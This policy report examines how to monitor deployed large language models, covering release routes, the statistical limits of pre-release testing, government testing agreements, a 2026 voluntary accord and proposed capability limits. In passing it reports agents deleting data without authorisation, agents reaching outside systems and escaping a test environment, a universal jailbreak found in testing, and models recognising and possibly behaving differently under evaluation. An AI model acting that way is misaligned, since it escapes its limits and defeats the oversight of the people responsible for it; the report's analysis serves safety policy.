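# Coordinating Policy and Research on the Deployment of Large Language Models, and Monitoring Them for Harms

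## Why harms must be looked for after release

A large language model is a computer program that answers typed requests with text, and increasingly with computer code or commands to other software. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from written rules. The developer, the organisation that trains the model and decides how to release it, starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and corrects them until the network is good at predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Further training steers the model towards answers that people find helpful and away from answers that could do harm. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek are among the best-known examples.

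Training a model to predict text works well, but it leaves developers partly unsure of what they have made. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that predicting text only partly overlaps with developers' goal of an accurate and useful product, and that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Developers therefore cannot give a quantified guarantee that a model will avoid a given kind of harm, and they learn what it does by observing it.

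Pre-deployment evaluation is testing before release, mostly in controlled settings. Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system and its effects once people have put it to real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, uses the term more narrowly, for monitoring of the system and the components it directly interacts with, and divides the work into six categories. The wider meaning suits the subject better because much of the harm appears far from the system. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or crossed a limit that someone had set for it, though each law has its own narrower definition. A near-miss is an event that falls short of an incident but creates a foreseeable risk of one. A flaw is a reproducible weakness in a model or product that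 could lead to harm, whether or not it has yet done so.

US federal documents have used "super intelligence" to mean AI since autumn 2026, following an executive order of 29 September announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on agency websites in December. The rest of this report uses "AI".

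### How a model reaches people, and who can see what

The simplest way for a model to reach users is through the developer's own app, such as ChatGPT, where one company trains the model, runs it and owns the product. Developers also sell access through a programming interface (an API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive the answers. A customer that uses the model in its own product or service is called a deployer. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning product that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its users dealt with Duolingo, which passed their text to the company running the model.

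The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download and run them. A model can also work as an agent, using software that lets it browse the web, run code or change files over many steps with little supervision. An agent may use a model deployed in any of the other ways, but it leaves traces in more places.

Usage data are records, complete or aggregated, of what people ask a model and what it answers or does. Who holds them depends on how the model is released.

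| Route | What the developer can see | What others can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Conversations and patterns across accounts, within its privacy rules | Users see their own conversations; families, doctors and police see consequences |
| Paid programming interface | Requests and answers, if it runs the model itself; the customer, but seldom the person behind a request | The customer sees what its software does with the answers |
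| Deployer's product | A stream of requests with little context | The deployer sees its users, their complaints and the product around the model |
| Open-weight model | Nothing, once others run their own copies | A cloud company may see usage data if it hosts the copy; on private hardware, only the person running it |
| Agent using tools | The model's steps, if it runs the model | Owners of the websites, files and accounts that the agent touches see effects, often without knowing that an agent caused them |

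Contracts and habits limit what each party can see of a model's use. Users and deployers expect confidentiality from the model's host, although Stein and colleagues point out that hosts might still process usage data anonymously for safety or commercial reasons. The host may be a cloud company, as Microsoft was for the French developer Mistral, and that company then holds the records. Even an employer may not know which models its staff use. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that employees with an authorised AI tool still take some of their questions to a personal account.

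Open-weight models are especially hard to monitor. Someone could count and sample usage at a large cloud host, but there is no central place to do this when a model runs on thousands of private machines. Bengio and colleagues add that no developer can recall published weights or make users install a fix, and that users can remove the safeguards.

Many of the people a model affects never use it. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of recruiters who screen CVs with GPT-4 and might reject applicants because of their names. The applicant sees a rejection letter, the recruiter sees a ranking, and the developer sees at most a request to compare some CVs. Someone would have to compare many of these records to detect discrimination.

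### Four kinds of harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A monitoring plan works better if it treats uninstructed action as a fourth kind, separate from ordinary malfunction, because the evidence for it is found in different places.

Misuse is deliberately using a model to cause harm, as when a criminal group has a model write malicious code for a cyberattack. Usage data may reveal misuse, but users have good reason to hide their purpose, and can rephrase a request or split the job into steps that each look innocent.

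In a malfunction, the user asks for nothing harmful but the model fails them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. Such a conversation can seem satisfactory to the user at the time. The patient who acts on the advice, or a doctor, may discover the problem later, but neither has a routine way to tell the developer.

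AI agents can also act without instruction. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) drew on logs of real agent sessions that included unauthorised actions, such as deleting data. A control incident is an event in which an AI agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that breach the limits set for it. The agent breaches of 2026, covered in the discussion of incident response, are examples. An agent's final message to the user may not mention such actions, so an investigator needs the log of what the agent did.

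Slow social effects have no single event behind them, so a system that only collects incident reports would miss them. Apps that offer an AI companion have tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of these users show increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. The apps may not be the cause, since lonely people may be more likely to seek them out. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to measure the same people repeatedly over months, preferably alongside similar people who do not use the apps.

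### What testing before release leaves open

Developers test their models before release, and the results change their decisions. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The case for continuing to look for harms after release is that even honest, well-run tests are limited in what they can establish.

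Even if the tests mirrored real use perfectly, they could still miss a good deal of harm. Drug companies and their regulators face the same difficulty with side effects too rare to turn up in a trial, and they use a shortcut called the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, if none of n patients suffers a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n.

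If p is the true rate of harmful conversations, the chance that n independent test conversations are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of a clean result would be below 5%.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no harm. The 95% upper bound on the true rate of harmful conversations would still be about 3 in 10,000. If the released model handles 100 million conversations a day, up to 30,000 of them could be harmful, though the true number might be zero. Rates well below the upper bound are also troublesome. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a test of 10,000 would find no harm about nine times in ten, but the released model would produce around 1,000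 harmful conversations a day. To lower the upper bound to one harmful conversation a day, the developer would need 300 million test conversations with no harm found, equal to three days of real traffic.

Those figures are invented, but the gap in scale is real. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and real use at billions of queries a day. They estimate the probability that each query will produce a harmful answer, rather than recording whether one answer was harmful. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities rise as the test set grows, and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse forecasts. This can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but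 the method reaches only two or three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and the illustrative example needs four. It also assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as the real ones.

A model can give different answers to the same input, and small changes in wording matter a great deal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment that generated 25 rewrites of harmful queries and compared the probability of a harmful answer across versions with the same meaning. The probabilities varied so much that an estimate for a single query was a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Estimates over many queries were better guides. Users also supply variations that no tester thought of. Research reviewed by Bengio and colleagues found that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get round some models' safety training.

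Results also depend on the form of the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and warns against judging a model that will be used as an agent by its direct answers alone. Test results may also no longer hold if the model is changed afterward. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers retrained models to sound warmer. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. A deployer who wants a friendlier product could make the same kind of change and see no sign of the problem in the benchmark scores.

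A model may also behave better because it is being tested. Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, asked 12 models to tell evaluations from real use in 746 transcripts, 413 of which came from evaluations. The reported score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. Because the models were asked to make this distinction, the scores do not measure whether they would make it unprompted or act on it.

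The evidence on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that puts models in charge of simulated robots, three open-weight models acted unsafely less often in episodes where their written reasoning suggested a test. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes with such a suspicion and 39% of those without. Yet the study found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model's reasoning identified the simulation and noted that refusing might be the correct answer, but concluded that it should carry out the hazardous pour anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which stated awareness of a test had little effect on behaviour. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (how far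 its behaviour fits its developer's intentions) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) puts stated awareness at roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. It is unknown how much such awareness makes models look safer in tests than they are in use. More tests of the same kind will not reveal this, but comparing test results with behaviour in real use might.

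### Why no one party does enough alone

Evidence of harm after release exists, but it is scattered among several groups. Developers hold most of the usage data. Victims, hospitals, schools and police see outcomes, governments have legal powers, and outside researchers have methods and some independence from the companies. Each group could do more with what it has, but also has reasons not to.

Monitoring requires computing power and skilled staff, and participants in NIST's workshops doubted that customers would pay extra for it. A developer that delays a release to look harder for harms may lose ground to a less careful rival, and disclosing what it finds brings bad publicity and legal exposure. Much of the benefit of monitoring goes to people who have no dealings with the company. The person whose image appears in a fake nude, for example, is usually not a customer. Liability law could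 make the company pay for some of that harm, but Bengio and colleagues judge it uncertain whether existing rules can, because harm is difficult to trace to a design choice and responsibility is spread across developers, deployers and users.

Developers have some reason to look for harms, because they want to keep criminals off their services and learn where the product fails. Some already scan conversations and close the accounts of state-backed hackers. But they have no such incentive to look for harms that lead to neither customer complaints nor headlines, which include slow social effects and many malfunctions.

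A deployer knows its users but cannot see inside the model, and may mistake a general fault in the model for one limited to its own system. Customer confidentiality also gives it a reason to keep problems to itself. Victims often do not know that an AI system was involved or that they could report the harm. If a hospital began asking patients about chatbots, its staff would spend time collecting information that would mainly help developers and patients at other hospitals.

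Governments could compel disclosure, but many agencies lack the expertise to know what to ask for. Legislation takes years while models improve every month, and a country that fears falling behind its rivals has a motive to regulate lightly. Stein and Dunlop, who favour more monitoring, warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI limits political freedom, which is also a good reason for restraint. Outside researchers would gladly do more of the monitoring, but they depend on companies for access and on others for funding. Stein and colleagues caution that industry-funded monitoring can be poor when the incentives are wrong.

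Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should take the lead, because they can require reports, act as a neutral party when reporting is voluntary, and follow up on what they learn. They cite medicines, where the US drug regulator links effects across the population to individual doctors' observations, and transport, where accident investigation has sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. The comparison supports the principle more than any particular design. Unlike a prescription, which leaves a record of the drug and dose in the patient's file, a conversation with a chatbot leaves no record there. Anyone who wants to know whether a model's advice injured a patient must therefore match the hospital's notes to a conversation stored by one company and, quite possibly, to a version of the model that another company has since replaced.

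## Agreeing the terms of a release

No party can find a model's harms alone, so the terms that developers and governments agree before its release matter a great deal. These terms settle who may use the model and with what restrictions, who tests it beforehand and for how long, and what the developer must tell the government. They also limit how anyone can monitor the model later, most of all when the developer publishes the weights.

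Governments and developers have four main instruments. In a public pledge, companies announce what they intend to do, often at a government's invitation. A testing agreement gives a safety institute access to one company's models, usually in confidence. A technical standard sets out a procedure that experts have agreed on. Companies can adopt it and pay a certifier to check that they follow it. A statute is compulsory for every company it covers.

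| Instrument | Speed | Who verifies | What a breach costs | What reaches the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Days to months | The company, or auditors it hires | Bad publicity; in the US, perhaps a case for deceiving consumers | What the company chooses to publish |
| Testing agreement | Months to negotiate, then days or weeks for each model | The institute, for the parts it can test | No fine; either side can walk away | Access to the model before release, and the institute's own results |
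| Technical standard | Years | The company or a paid certifier | Loss of a certificate, and of customers who require one | Usually nothing |
| Statute | Years, including the wait before it applies | A regulator or prosecutor | Fines: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the EU's AI Act; up to $1 million per violation under California's law | Whatever documents the law lists, and more where the regulator can demand it |

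The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could enforce its rules for general-purpose models only from August 2026. The process was slow, but the resulting terms are mandatory. CGTN (2026), contrasting the Act with American practice, notes that its rules for the most powerful models include duties on safety testing and incident reporting. Several US states have passed narrower laws, which Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes as requiring companies to describe and publish their safety practices. California also requires large developers to follow the practices they publish, but the developers still write those practices themselves.

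Technical standards should fill that gap by defining good practice, but so far they do not. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that the main AI risk standards largely predate general-purpose models and suit systems built for one task. Under such a standard, a company begins by writing down the system's intended use and operating conditions. This is manageable for software that reads X-rays, but a company whose model will answer almost anything must also foresee unintended uses and misuse. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A certificate under these standards is therefore stronger evidence that a company is well organised than that its model is safe.

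### Release terms from 2019 to 2024

Staged release means giving access to a model in steps, to more people or with fewer restrictions each time, and studying each step. OpenAI tried it in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its day. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it began by publishing only the smallest of four versions. The sizes below are in parameters, or weights, and the results come from OpenAI's own accounts of the release.

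| Date in 2019 | Version published | Purpose of the step | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Let outsiders study a weak version while OpenAI watched for misuse | Talk of misuse on public forums, but no direct misuse found |
| May | 355 million, with the larger versions going to selected research partners | Give partners time to study misuse and detection | People surveyed by Cornell researchers rated its text 6.07 out of 10 for credibility |
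| August | 774 million | See how much a larger model added | A credibility rating of 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Complete the release and study detection of the full model's text | A credibility rating of 6.91; OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text |

In the survey, going from 355 million to 774 million parameters raised the credibility rating by 0.65 points, but going to 1.5 billion added only 0.19. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to publish the full model. But the company had monitored public forums, where careful propagandists would not reveal their plans, and it could not see how people used downloaded copies. It also did not fully control the timetable. Within days of the August release, two graduate students published their own version of the full model, which OpenAI was still withholding.

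By 2022, developers were selling access through programming interfaces, which let them monitor usage and cut off customers. In June of that year, three of them, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, issued joint advice on deploying language models. They recommended publishing rules of use and enforcing them, for example by filtering content, limiting how fast a customer can send requests, approving applications before launch and watching for unusual activity. They also advised developers to document known weaknesses and disclose what they learned about misuse. The advice set no deadlines or thresholds, and no one was responsible for checking whether developers followed it.

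The White House obtained firmer promises from seven companies in July 2023, and nine more companies joined later. The eight commitments included internal and external testing before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting unreleased weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent but undisclosed security would also have scored zero, so these figures may understate what companies did, but they show how little an outsider could confirm two years later.

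For a short time, the US government also legally required developers of major AI systems to hand over their safety test results. The Biden administration began doing this in January 2024 under the Defense Production Act, a law about supplies for national defence. Boak (2024) noted in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies had agreed on categories of test but did not yet have to meet a common standard, so officials would have received results that they could not easily compare. The requirement rested on a presidential order and did not outlast Biden's presidency. Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Donald Trump, on taking office in January 2025, ordered officials to end the previous administration's measures regulating advanced models.

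At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to define the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company chose its own thresholds, but all had to publish them by a summit in Paris in February 2025, which made the pledge easy to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies of this kind in early 2025, some of which had not been at Seoul.

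### Government testing before release

The US safety institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Under an earlier name, it signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to major new models before and after release. In 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The newsletter Superintelligence reported that Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on the same day as its CAISI agreement, and that the British side deliberately made its agreement broader.

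Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for such testing. It lets the government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before their release, and participation is voluntary for developers, according to Newsday (2026). The month was a compromise, since an earlier draft had specified 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites an account that Trump put off signing that draft after objections from industry, including from the investor David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI.

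The order also encourages developers to let certain operators of critical infrastructure use the model during the same 30 days as the institute, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, and early access gives the defenders a head start. Officials went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The framework includes confidentiality terms and a classified threshold, according to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). Keeping the threshold secret may be sensible if it would reveal to an adversary what the government fears most, but the public then cannot tell whether a developer that released a model untested was ignoring the framework or had a model that fell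 below the threshold.

A testing period of "up to" a month has no minimum, so a developer that hands over a model two days before launch has still taken part. When the period starts matters as much as how long it lasts, because developers adjust safeguards until the last moment. If testing starts before they finish, the institute may spend the whole period examining a version that users will never have.

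Under the rules on publication, the public has to rely mostly on summaries. The two institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, in each case after the model had been released. Developers often include some of an institute's findings in the documents they issue at launch, so neither these documents nor the joint reports give outsiders a chance to object beforehand.

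In both countries the developer makes the final decision. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called the June order a step in the right direction but told CGTN that government needed the power "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk". Developers now hand over models early partly because the institutes cannot block a release. If the institutes could, developers would have more reason to argue over access and contest unwelcome results. Whether the institutes have the staff and independence for such a role is discussed later, with institutions.

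### A launch with restrictions for unvetted users

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how these terms work under pressure. OpenAI let AISI test the model beforehand, and AISI found it the most capable yet on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) gives the following account of the launch.

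1. OpenAI planned to release the model to everyone but have it refuse worrying cyber requests from ordinary users. Only people vetted under a programme called Trusted Access could make such requests.
2. AISI tested those safeguards. With six hours of expert work it found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the refusals whatever the request.
3. OpenAI reported that it had dealt with the problem, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified.
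4. AISI could not properly test the final version for itself.
5. OpenAI released the model, with monitoring of users' requests and bans for accounts that raised too many warnings.

Early testing helped, because OpenAI learned of a serious flaw before launch. But a fix for one jailbreak may leave a similar one open, and the team best placed to check had no chance to do so. The public had to take OpenAI's word that the fix worked. Transformer acknowledges that the fix may well have been sound, but objects to a system in which the company assesses its own fix and then decides whether to launch.

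Anthropic was more cautious with Mythos, a model of similar or slightly greater ability in cyberattacks. It withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to selected organisations, almost all of them American, and to AISI. This avoided relying on the model's refusals, but it meant Anthropic had to choose who could use Mythos to defend themselves. Central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried about being at a disadvantage. Even within the US government, the National Security Agency was reportedly using the model while the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity reportedly had no access. A leak involving Mythos that same week raised doubts about whether Anthropic could enforce its restrictions.

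Vetting also protects for only a limited time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its open-weight V4 model the same week and estimated that it was three to six months behind the leading models. If that estimate holds for dangerous abilities too, a restricted launch gives defenders a few months to repair their systems before anyone can download a comparable model.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

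During the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, which the discussion of incident response takes up. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models are to set up four layers of control:

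1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls and monitoring work as intended and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
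4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

Banks and large listed companies have a similar arrangement because bad news tends to go no further than the manager who would have to act on it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that The New York Times reported, on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee in direct contact with the safety staff might have heard those warnings, but it would still have had to act on them against the wishes of the same executives.

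A bank's auditors, however, work to published accounting rules, and a regulator can punish both them and the bank. AI auditors have no such settled rules, for the reasons Ziosi and colleagues give, and the Accord names no one to enforce it. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that a company faces no stated consequence for ignoring the Accord. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could meet all four conditions with an auditor who looked at very little. All the layers report to the company's board, so the government could learn of a failed audit only if the company chose to disclose it.

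Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president defended working with the companies instead of regulating them. This approach has a reasonable practical case, since the companies signed within weeks of the disclosures, while a statute would have taken years, and nobody yet knows enough about auditing AI to write good rules for it. Trying out audits first could give legislators something to copy. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Sacks saw the companies as "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

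Amodei also argues for voluntary action on the grounds that it can start what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. The argument is plausible for practices that recruits and customers can see, but weaker for internal controls, which outsiders cannot compare. The low scores for protecting model weights under the 2023 commitments fit that pattern. The same essay outlines legislation that would include testing, auditing and limits on speed, so Amodei does not think such competition is enough.

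Two measures could make the outside audit more than a formality. One is to verify that companies comply with their own safety policies. According to Transformer, an Illinois bill would add such verification, building on the California and New York laws. The other is to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give people from several outside organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. They would notice if a company showed its auditor only favourable material, but they are there at the company's invitation and could lose their access.

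### Limits on capability

The agreements so far set safeguards for models that a company has already decided to build. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies should not build more capable models until they could show adequate safeguards. Employees of several developers had already supported the idea in July, when they signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who have since disagreed about how to measure capability.

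Pachocki suggested in November that developers adopt common limits, and that each company stay below a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a set milestone. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Suppose a model gives probability pᵢ to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually appears at position i in a text. The model's loss is the average of −ln pᵢ over the text, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If the model gave the right token a probability of one in eight every time, its loss would be ln 8, about 2.08, and its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

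Perplexity is an attractive measure partly because developers already calculate it during pretraining, the text-prediction stage of training. It also keeps its meaning better than a limit on computing power, which becomes less strict whenever someone finds a way to get more from the same chips. A member of METR's staff makes this point in comments collected by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although they show competitors where the company stands.

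On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, endorsed the plan on the company's behalf in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the limits on how far AI may exceed people could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their argument that the rules must be shared, or careful companies will fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a test environment, and Altman and Brockman wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin also notes that they did not say where the first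 limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Kaplan welcomed the idea on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss figures in return. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's examples, which use an overall capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

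Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

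Open-weight models provide some evidence on the size of the first problem. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared models with the same underlying perplexity but different release dates. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading private models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially once a limit gives companies a reason to focus entirely on other methods. Such a limit might still be worth having, provided nobody expects it to stop progress altogether.

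Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's capability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The second matters most for an agreement because it bears on the safeguards. A company can use perplexity to determine when it has reached a limit, but not whether it is ready to go past it. None of the proposals yet gives a test of monitoring that a company could fail. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how well people oversee the actions of its agents, and these could become the basis for such a test.

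Altman, Brockman and Kaplan were writing about agreements between companies, whereas the British government wants one between states. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact, which has no text yet, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The main advantage of negotiating in the G20 is that it includes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. But the G20 works by consensus, and the US administration has just chosen self-regulation at home, so a text that every member could sign might contain little beyond principles.

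### Signs that terms are failing

Shrinking time for tests is one warning sign that can appear before a model causes any harm. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers just days to assess some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Automated testing has become faster since, so fewer days don't necessarily mean less testing. Readers of a developer's safety report should check when outside testers received the model, and treat missing dates as a bad sign.

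Partial access is harder to spot, because a developer may truthfully state in a report that a government institute tested the model. It helps to know whether the institute had the model without its safeguards, an early version, or the released version, because only tests of the released version can confirm that the safeguards work as released. AISI disclosed that it could not confirm this for GPT-5.5. If confidentiality terms had prevented that disclosure, OpenAI's account of the repair would have been the only one available.

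Promises without deadlines are common in the newest proposals. The Seoul commitments had a deadline, so METR could count who had met it. OpenAI's proposed limits have yet to be defined, and no one can break them until someone sets the first one. Amodei describes Anthropic's actions under his framework as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", which leaves the timing to the company.

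Even a definite promise may not last. Anthropic once promised in its safety policy to pause training until it had adequate safeguards, but it has since removed that promise. According to Coinlive, Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic did so because one company's promise to stop means little if its competitors carry on. Any signatory of the Accord could give the same reason for dropping out.

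## Choosing which harms to measure

An agreement can oblige a company to monitor its model, but someone has to decide what to count. The worry that chatbots may be bad for people in distress is reasonable but too vague to check against data. A team could count conversations that mention suicide, dangerous answers from the model, or users who later need hospital treatment. These numbers come from different records and may move in opposite directions. If a model gets better at handling distress, more people may confide in it while fewer of them receive a dangerous answer. Much of what monitoring can find therefore depends on the choice of indicator, which is a number measured repeatedly to track a harm.

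### Six categories of monitoring

Rao and colleagues divide the monitoring of AI systems into six categories, a useful checklist for choosing indicators. They started with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, and took suggestions for the list from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people through NIST's AI Consortium. They expanded their review to 87 papers, and reviewers sorted statements from the papers and workshops by theme.

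This is a good way to learn what practitioners struggle with, but not how common each problem is, because NIST chose whom to invite to the smaller workshops and found many of the papers in the reference lists of other papers. The study includes a question for each category but prescribes no indicators, so the indicators in the table are only illustrations.

| Category | Question | Possible indicator | Gaps and obstacles in the study |
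|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sampled answers that an expert marks wrong, compared with the share at launch | Few established baselines; little data with known right answers |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Minutes of downtime a month | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its answers good? | Share of users with a session of over three hours in a given week | Little knowledge of who the users are or what they intend |
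| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Share of a fixed set of known jailbreaks that still work each month | Models that may behave differently when someone is watching |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Share of sampled requests that break the terms of use | Little tracking of such violations; rules that differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Change in loneliness over six months among users and similar non-users | No settled measures of benefit; incident logs that miss harm spread over thousands of people |

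A harm can belong in several rows of the table. If a chatbot gives a suicidal teenager dangerous advice, the system has malfunctioned, the conversation has gone badly for a vulnerable user, and the company may have broken a law on protecting children. Looking for rows with no indicator is more useful than arguing about where each harm belongs.

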